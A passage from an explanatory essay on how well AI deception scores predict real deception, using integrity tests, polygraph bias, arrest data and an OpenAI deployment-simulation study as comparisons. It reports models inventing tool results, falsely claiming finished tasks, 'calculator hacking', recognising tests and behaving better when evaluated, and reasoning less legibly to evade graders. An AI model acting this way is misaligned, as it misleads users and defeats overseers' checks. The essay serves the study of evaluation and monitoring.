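For a public database, d is the recording share, which could be tiny. Suppose a model has ten million sessions and no entries, and the share is 0.05%, as in the earlier invented coding-agent example. The limit is then 3 ÷ 5,000, or six in 10,000 sessions, so the model could have deceived its users in up to 6,000 sessions. If nobody knows the recording share, an empty record sets no limit.

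## How have other fields tested scores against misconduct that is rarely detected?

Psychologists and criminologists have checked scores against employee theft and street crime for decades, although, as with AI deception, nobody knows what share of either is recorded. They have had to use the outcomes available, mainly personnel files, confessions and arrests. Each of these has a rough equivalent in the records of AI deception.

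### Do integrity tests predict theft?

Many American employers, especially in retail, give job applicants integrity tests. "Overt" tests include direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about past thefts. Personality-based tests assess traits such as reliability without making their purpose obvious.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 correlations between integrity test scores and behaviour at work in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992). For misconduct such as theft, absence and drug use, the average correlation was 0.58 when people admitted the behaviour themselves and 0.32 when the information came from other sources, such as company records, cash shortages or supervisors. A journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, appeared in 1993.

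A later review, limited to 104 studies that met professional standards, found a wider gap. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) reported that integrity test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported misconduct, 0.15 with employee records and 0.11 with reports by other people.

Neither records nor admissions show how well the tests predict actual theft. Records leave out thieves who don't get caught, which weakens the correlation with test scores. Admissions depend on candour, and test answers may too, so the two can correlate even if the test doesn't predict theft. The table shows two invented tests, each given to 1,000 employees.

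| | Failed the test (500 people) | Passed (500 people) | Correlation with failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: stole | 200 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Test 1: caught stealing | 10 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Test 2: stole | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Test 2: admitted stealing | 150 | 0 | 0.42 |

In a hypothetical company, people who fail integrity Test 1 steal twice as often as those who pass. The employer catches one thief in 20 from each group, so the correlation between test results and recorded theft falls almost to zero, although people who failed are still caught twice as often. Test 2 measures only candour. Candid employees fail because they admit to being tempted, and those who have stolen admit that too. Guarded employees deny everything and pass. Test 2 does not predict theft, but its correlation with admissions equals the one that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found. Real integrity tests are better than Test 2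 because they also predict recorded misconduct to some extent.

Ones and colleagues recognised that outside sources miss undetected theft and that people's wish to look good may make their admissions less accurate. They left open which measure is more valid. Timing also complicates their comparison, because every study that used admissions collected them at about the same time as the test answers. Timing can make a large difference. For overt tests, the average correlation with misconduct recorded by outside sources was 0.94 when researchers tested current employees and measured misconduct at the same time, but 0.39 when they tested applicants and measured misconduct later.

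The correlation was 0.13 when overt tests were given to applicants and later compared with detected theft alone. The 0.39 covers broader misconduct, including lateness and disciplinary problems. Ones and colleagues suspect that the tests measure general conscientiousness rather than a tendency to steal. They calculated that correcting for very unreliable theft records, with a reliability of 0.30, would raise the 0.13 only to 0.20. This correction assumes that thieves get caught more or less at random, but thieves who are careful to avoid detection may also be careful about how they answer the tests.

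An AI study could similarly make a score look better at predicting deception than it is by counting every kind of misbehaviour by agents. Open disobedience is easier to see than deception, so a score might predict total recorded misbehaviour well but predict deception badly.

Candour, in this case the developer's, could also mislead an AI study. A company that publishes unflattering deception scores may also publish more of its incidents, while a secretive company publishes little of either. Scores and incident counts would then correlate across companies even if they reflected only openness. Having outsiders run the tests would remove part of this problem, and comparing models from the same developer would remove more of it.

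### Why couldn't the two reviews be reconciled?

The 2012 review started a dispute in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) objected that the review used only part of the data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) interpreted the review as confirming that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct, and attributed its more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

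Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the earlier review met their criteria. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high correlations, up to 0.80 for those involving polygraphs.

The two sides also disagreed about whether research by test publishers was biased. The correlation with job performance was 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues argued that such a gap need not mean bias. This is fair, because publishers may have studied different jobs or used better tests. But the same question will arise whenever a developer validates a deception score for its own models.

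Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile conflicting meta-analyses of integrity tests by comparing results from studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and didn't rely on self-reports. They concluded that neither exclusion rules nor statistical corrections were likely to explain the disagreement. They couldn't find the cause because neither side had documented every estimate it used. A study of deception scores should therefore publish its full list of incidents, with the model and classification for each, so that others can find the entries they disagree about.

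### Why do confessions make the polygraph look accurate?

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance, while an examiner asks questions. To measure its accuracy in criminal cases, researchers need to know which suspects were lying, and they often rely on confessions.

The psychologist William Iacono explained in 1991 why studies that check polygraph results against confessions can miss the test's mistakes. When a guilty suspect fails the test, the examiner presses for a confession and often gets one. When a guilty suspect passes, the police may look elsewhere and never learn the truth, so the study leaves out a case the polygraph got wrong.

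The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, gives an example with 300 guilty suspects. Of these, 200 fail the test and 100 pass, so it detects 67%. If 30% of those who fail confess, and 10% of those who pass, there are 60 and 10 confessions. A researcher who studies only these 70 confirmed cases will find that 60 of them failed, and will report a detection rate of 86%. In general:

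apparent detection rate = s × k ÷ (s × k + 1 − s)

Here s is the true detection rate, and k is how many times more likely a guilty suspect is to confess after failing the test than after passing it. If k is 3, a true rate of 80% appears to be 92%. A test no better than a coin toss, which guilty suspects fail half the time, appears to catch 75% of them. If suspects confess only after failing, that same test appears to catch 100%.

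Researchers have debated the size of this effect ever since. The American Polygraph Association's journal published *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* in 2019, nearly three decades after the original argument.

The bias makes good field results hard to trust. The National Research Council found only seven field datasets that met its minimum standards, with 582 tests in total. Their median accuracy index was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for 52 laboratory datasets. The index is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council concluded that both figures probably overstate accuracy in real investigations, even though they are similar. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) cites the Council's conclusion that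 the most common type of polygraph test does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. Supporters of the test claim an accuracy of 90% or more.

A suspect's confession, like a chatbot's, can be false. According to the Center for Inquiry (2005), some people have trusted the polygraph so completely that they doubted their own memories and thought they must be guilty.

### What if a developer searches hardest where the score is worst?

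Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call verification bias, when a positive test result prompts the further examinations that confirm the disease. A developer could easily introduce it into a study of deception scores, because a bad score is a sensible reason to look more closely at a model's logs.

Suppose two models have equal use and each deceives its users 1,000 times. Model A has a deception score of 2% and Model B has a score of 20%. The developer searches a random 1% of Model A's sessions and 10% of Model B's, and finds 10 deceptions by Model A and 100 by Model B. The counts differ tenfold, as the scores do, although the models are equally deceptive. Uneven searching can therefore make a useless test look excellent, whereas most of the problems described so far can hide the value of a good test.

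A simple fix here is to divide each count by the share of sessions searched, which gives 1,000 for both models. But this works only if the developer picks the sessions at random and searches them equally thoroughly. If investigators choose Model B's most suspicious sessions, they can't tell what share of its deceptions they have found.

The National Research Council suggested a stricter design for polygraphs, in which researchers file the results away without acting on them and later use the same method to establish the truth about everyone tested. A developer shouldn't ignore an alarming deception score for the sake of a study, but it could search a fixed random sample of every model's sessions for incidents, hide the scores from the people searching, and use only that sample for validation. Other staff could still investigate the worrying model as thoroughly as they liked. Closely monitoring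 a withheld model such as GPT-6.1 Astra in internal work would provide useful evidence about its score only if OpenAI monitored models with better scores just as closely.

*Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) compared guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects caught by other means. Researchers could use existing incident data to make a similar comparison between deceptions that a developer found by searching and those that users reported. If high scores go with high counts only among the deceptions that the developer found, the search probably explains the correlation. But user reports aren't fully independent of the scores either, since people who have read about a model's bad score may watch it more carefully.

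### When is arrest a fair substitute for offending?

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The scores are supposed to show how likely someone is to commit another crime, but researchers usually check them against arrests. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and what they look for.

In the invented example below, equal numbers of people live in a lightly policed area and a heavily policed one.

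| | Commit an offence within a year | Chance of arrest after an offence | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light policing, lower risk | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Light policing, higher risk | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Heavy policing, lower risk | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Heavy policing, higher risk | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Arrests rank the two groups within each area correctly and preserve the 2:1 ratio between them, but they can reverse the order of groups from different areas. The group that offends most, at 40%, has fewer arrests than the group that offends least, because police in the latter group's area are four times as likely to make an arrest after an offence. Incident reports can reverse the order of AI models in the same way if a larger share of one model's misconduct is recorded than another's.

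The problem is worse if the risk score is also built from arrests. Suppose each group's score is its past arrest rate and policing stays the same. Across the four groups, the score's correlation would be +1 with future arrests but only 0.14 with offending. Checking the score against new arrests would never reveal the problem, because policing distorts both in the same way.

This limits what a tester can achieve by splitting AI incidents by date, the remedy suggested earlier for tests built from real cases. A test based on programmers' posts from last year may predict their posts next year well. But it may still miss the lies that models tell to patients or schoolchildren, because those groups didn't post about them in either year.

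One common response in criminology is to count only arrests for violent crime, assuming that enforcement is more even for serious offences. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues examined that assumption in 2021, using police records of violent offences in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. The records include offences that led to no arrest, so the researchers could compare the chance of arrest for Black and white offenders. The size and even the direction of the disparities depended on the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence.

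Keeping only the most serious AI incidents may therefore not make models comparable either. One correction factor per developer would probably not be enough, since users might notice a larger share of the lies told by a company's coding agent than by a rival's, but a smaller share of those told by its chatbot. Each developer would need a separate factor for each kind of deception. Fogliato and colleagues could look for such differences because the police had also recorded offences that did not lead to an arrest, although crimes that nobody reported were still missing.

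### Where does the comparison with people fail?

In principle, AI researchers are better able to find out whether misconduct occurred. A developer that has kept its logs can search last year's sessions for lies that nobody noticed, while a shop can't go back and watch its stockroom for missed thefts. The developer can also rerun a model on the same input, adding or removing a reason to deceive. Polygraph researchers can't do this in real cases. The National Research Council doubted that anyone could randomly assign people to lie or tell the truth with stakes as high as in a criminal investigation, partly because those told to lie might drop out.

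These advantages last only while the records and the model are still available. METR, for example, couldn't rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Faking may also be a bigger problem for AI deception tests than for integrity tests given to people. Job applicants know they are being tested and have an obvious reason to look honest. Even so, in the review by Ones and colleagues, personality-based integrity tests predicted later misconduct about as well for applicants as for employees, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.26. But if some AI models recognise a deception test and behave better while others don't notice it, their ranking will partly reflect how well each model recognises tests.

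The greatest disadvantage of studying AI incidents is the small number of subjects. Every employee has a score and a work history, so a large retailer can supply thousands of pairs for a correlation. An AI model may have millions of users, but their sessions combine into a single rate of deception to compare with the model's score. Integrity tests have a correlation of 0.15 with misconduct in employee records. If deception scores predicted incidents only that well, a study would need about 350 independent models for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

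## Do samples of ordinary use give a better outcome than incident reports?

A developer can measure deception without waiting for somebody to notice a lie and report it. It can take a random sample of its production traffic (the conversations and tasks of its real users), check each answer for deception, and divide the number of deceptive answers by the number of answers checked.

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 random answers from each of two models and finds 200 deceptions by one and 100 by the other. It knows how many answers it checked, so a popular model doesn't look worse just because more people use it. Harmless lies count as much as harmful ones, whether or not anyone publicizes them. Luck also matters much less than in the incident databases, because a count of 200 has a 95% interval of roughly 172 to 228. A study would still need many models, but the outcome for each would be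 much more reliable.

### How did OpenAI test this?

In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI published a study that used such samples to check forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to estimate how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT before anyone had used it. Their method has four steps:

1. Take random conversations that users had with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
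2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, check these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For each of the last three launches, Williams and colleagues forecast the new model's behavior in 20 categories from conversations with the previous model. The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the results on a logarithmic scale. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were around tenfold or more.

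Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first version on 6 March, before the model's release. They registered a revised version on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic but before looking at the results, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. They made the forecasts for the two earlier launches in retrospect.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content such as hate speech or unhealthy emotional reliance. Seven of the other nine involve some form of deception. The table gives their rates per 100,000 answers.

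| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, found | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true that its chain of thought indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
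| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Incident reports miss many cases that samples of ordinary use would catch. At GPT-5.4's rate of 206.8 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 of its answers would contain more than 1,400 false claims about tools. The Loss of Control Observatory found 698 incidents of all kinds, across all models, in five months.

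### How good were the forecasts of deception?

The best forecast in the table is for false claims about tools. Their rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who had seen this forecast could have worked on the problem before release.

The worst forecast is for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

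Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that only the software could cause a difference. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software. They say they have since fixed the mismatch, but it will take another launch to show whether the fix works.

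A developer could also make a forecast without any simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast was closer than the simulation for five of the seven kinds of deception. The simulation did better only for false claims about tools and about background work.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast across all 20 categories by the probability it gave to the number of cases found later. The simulation beat the lazy forecast in 11 categories but did slightly worse on average, and the test found no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). This was largely because of the deception categories, where the simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on tools. An earlier analysis had favored the simulation more (p = 0.20), partly because it used a miscopied rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, 74 instead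 of 267.7. The researchers found the mistake themselves and report both results.

The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes a lot. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't use the simulation to tell in advance which categories will have them.

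### What does the correlation of 0.91 mean?

Most of the correlation comes from differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as praise or help for extremists in GPT-5.4's traffic, and they were far more common with GPT-5.2 too. Any forecast that gets these differences right will have a high correlation, even if it contains no information about the new model.

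On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate at 0.88 with the model's published rates. GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at 0.87, so by this measure the simulation adds almost nothing.

A validation study of deception scores needs a different correlation, measured across models for the same kind of deception. OpenAI's study has forecasts for only three launches, all from one company, and that is far too few to estimate this correlation.

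The other headline result has a similar limit. Among the 13 cases in which a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. All 13 cases concern disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts don't cover deception. The five cases that only the simulation got right involve two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, neither model had failed on any of the prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction.

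The study therefore didn't compare any ordinary deception score with deception in use. OpenAI could make a small comparison by running a test like MASK on the four models for which it has traffic rates.

### What can a sample of traffic get wrong?

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated answers and the real ones. That makes the forecasts easy to compare with the results, but agreement between the two doesn't show that the grades are right. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all lies, it will miss about half in both the simulation and real traffic, and the forecast will still look accurate.

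False alarms are a particular danger when deception is rare:

graded rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a model deceives in 100 of every 100,000 answers, and the grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest answers. It will flag 80 deceptive answers and about 100 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged answers will be honest. A model that deceives twice as often will have about 260 flagged answers, only 1.4 times as many. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they accept that the graders may be imperfect. People could check a few hundred flagged answers and a larger sample of unflagged ones for each model to estimate both kinds of error.

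The grader also reads the chain of thought, which has the weaknesses discussed earlier as evidence of intent. An answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. If a later model stopped writing down such doubts, its measured rate of fabricated facts would fall to zero even if it made up just as many. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

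The sample also includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all coding traffic from Codex. Software developers posted most of the Observatory's cases from 2026, so the main study and the best public record of deception cover largely different activities.

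Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. An agent's session can involve hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Another model therefore simulated the responses to the commands, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A version of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. With these resources, the simulation fooled it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%. This test measured only how realistic the simulation was. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but no later rates to compare them with, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were.

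Samples of ordinary use will also miss very rare deceptions. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 700,000 conversations has about a 7% chance of including a case.

Even a perfect sample describes only the weeks it comes from. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week for one model than between that model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A researcher who sampled one model in December and another in March could easily mistake this weekly variation for a difference in honesty between the models.

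Replaying the same conversations with several models solves part of this problem, because it removes differences in what each model's users ask for, such as when one model's users mostly write software and another's mostly want recipes. It also works for a model that never reaches the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, so a study wouldn't have to leave out the models with the worst scores. The result would still be a forecast, and forecasts can be very wrong, as the one for calculator hacking was.

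### Do models recognise deception tests?

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked it to classify each one. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It also labelled as tests 5.12% of replayed conversations and 99.99% of a collection of staged scheming tests.

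The researchers got the 99.99% figure by asking the model directly in a separate session, so it doesn't mean that the model recognised that share of the tests while taking them. The model also recognised every run of SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems unrelated to deception. It could often identify a test from obvious features, such as an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

The chains of thought are better evidence of what the model noticed at the time. GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment in 26.80% of the scheming runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Most of these remarks came from a single test about sabotage, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs. The model never made such a remark in eight of the 15 scheming tests. However, the researchers found more general reasoning about oversight, which they call "metagaming", in 61.87%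 of the scheming runs and 0.12% of real conversations. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions judged that metagaming often affected what the model did.

Suppose, for example, that Model A deceives in 6% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests, while Model B deceives in 3% of both. If Model A classifies every situation correctly, it will get a deception score of 1% and Model B will get 3%, although Model A deceives users twice as often.

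Researchers disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research declined to draw much from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested, according to the system card, which Ivanov quotes in a post. But in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects", although the model's internal workings largely seemed to distinguish tests from real use. The effect probably depends on the model and the test. MASK wasn't among the tests in OpenAI's study, so its scores could be affected more or less than the scores on those tests.

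Developers are already looking for tests that more closely resemble ordinary work. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic responded to that model's awareness of tests by using it internally for a period and by running it in sandboxes that Anthropic believed the model couldn't tell from real use. Replayed conversations have the advantage that users wrote them without any test in mind.

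### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Researchers outside the AI companies who lack private conversations to replay can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts from the older conversations were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is impressive for conversations two or three years old, but a weak basis for choosing between models.

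*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65 across models and categories. When the models were ranked within each category, which matters more here, the average rank correlation was 0.57, so WildChat contains some information about which model misbehaves more. All five models came from OpenAI, though, and nobody knows whether the result would hold between companies.

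WildChat does worst on deception. Sheahan and Carroll list six categories that are most relevant to agents, all among the seven deceptive behaviours in the table above: claiming unfinished work is complete, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. (The average error for all kinds of misalignment was only 3.6-fold, so the two figures presumably come from different ways of averaging.) The errors are larger because a model has few chances to lie about a long task in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist of only a greeting.

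Outsiders usually can't read a model's raw chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult conversations, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. But neither ranking measures real-world outcomes. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect common failures, such as hallucination or handling refusals badly, more than rare and serious ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking.

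Another way to use public conversations is to estimate how often the situations in a test occur in real life. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or only on simple proportions of passes and failures. For tests in which a model should refuse harmful requests, they propose:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

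Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the second kind. But requests for sexual content are also far more common in WildChat, at 5.93% of queries compared with 0.05%. By the formula, failures would happen about 800 times as often in real use. (Two of the four results that Yu and colleagues print, including the one for sexual content, don't follow from their own formula. The comparison here uses the recalculated value.)

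The same idea could change how models rank on deception. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, a user asks for a misleading press release once, and a task fails 200 times.

| | Lies in press releases | Lies about failed tasks | Simple average | Expected lies per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% | 26% | 4.5 |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20.1 |

Model A has the worse average score, but Model B would lie to users more than four times as often. Weighting situations by how often they arise could make a deception score a better predictor without adding test questions. It can't correct for models that behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and it gives almost no weight to rare lies that would do enormous damage. It also needs current figures for how often each situation arises, which developers could publish without revealing anyone's conversations.

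### Who else can examine real traffic?

No other developer appears to have published rates of deception in its traffic that can be compared with OpenAI's. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared raw chains of thought with outside evaluators, but that exercise covered agents working inside the companies, not conversations with customers.

Access seemed likely to improve in September 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first evaluator. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and the rules for access and reporting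 weren't settled.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cover training, OpenAI's tests and internal use of its models. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. None of the four assignments mentions a sample of users' conversations.

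Critics have focused on other restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

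Control over publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports in early October. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports but said it redacts confidential information.

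Counting deceptions in ordinary traffic would avoid much of this conflict. The evaluator wouldn't need the company's source code, messages or training methods. It could specify the sampling method and the grader, watch the company run both, and check several hundred grades by hand on the company's premises. The published result would be a handful of numbers for each model. Privacy would be the main difficulty, because somebody outside the company would have to read some real conversations, but OpenAI already strips identifying details from the ones it studies. It's important that the evaluator draws the sample, since a company that picks the weeks or the products can make its model look more honest.

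If evaluators did this at several companies with the same grader, they would produce the outcome measure that a validation study lacks.

### How could incident reports check a sample?

Incident reports would still be useful, because they come from people who weren't using the developer's grader or its list of categories. Suppose users supply shared links to 40 conversations in which investigators have confirmed that a model lied. The developer could mix these with ordinary conversations and run its grader on all of them. If the grader flags 30 of the 40, it catches about 75% of such lies, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. It would probably do worse on lies that users don't notice and so don't report.

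Reports can also reveal kinds of deception that nobody thought to look for. The agent running on Kimi that pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's 20 categories. A developer that learns of such a case can add a category and grade its stored conversations again. OpenAI has turned observed failures of a long-running agent into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

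Comparing the two sources would also show how much the public record misses for each model. Suppose samples show that Model A deceives in 200 of every 100,000 answers and Model B in 100. If Model A gives 500 million answers in a month and Model B gives 50 million, Model A deceives about 1,000,000 times and Model B about 50,000 times. If the public record lists 20 cases for Model A and 10 for Model B, it includes one in 50,000 of Model A's deceptions and one in 5,000 of Model B's. Ranking the models by recorded cases per answer would then wrongly make Model B look more deceptive.
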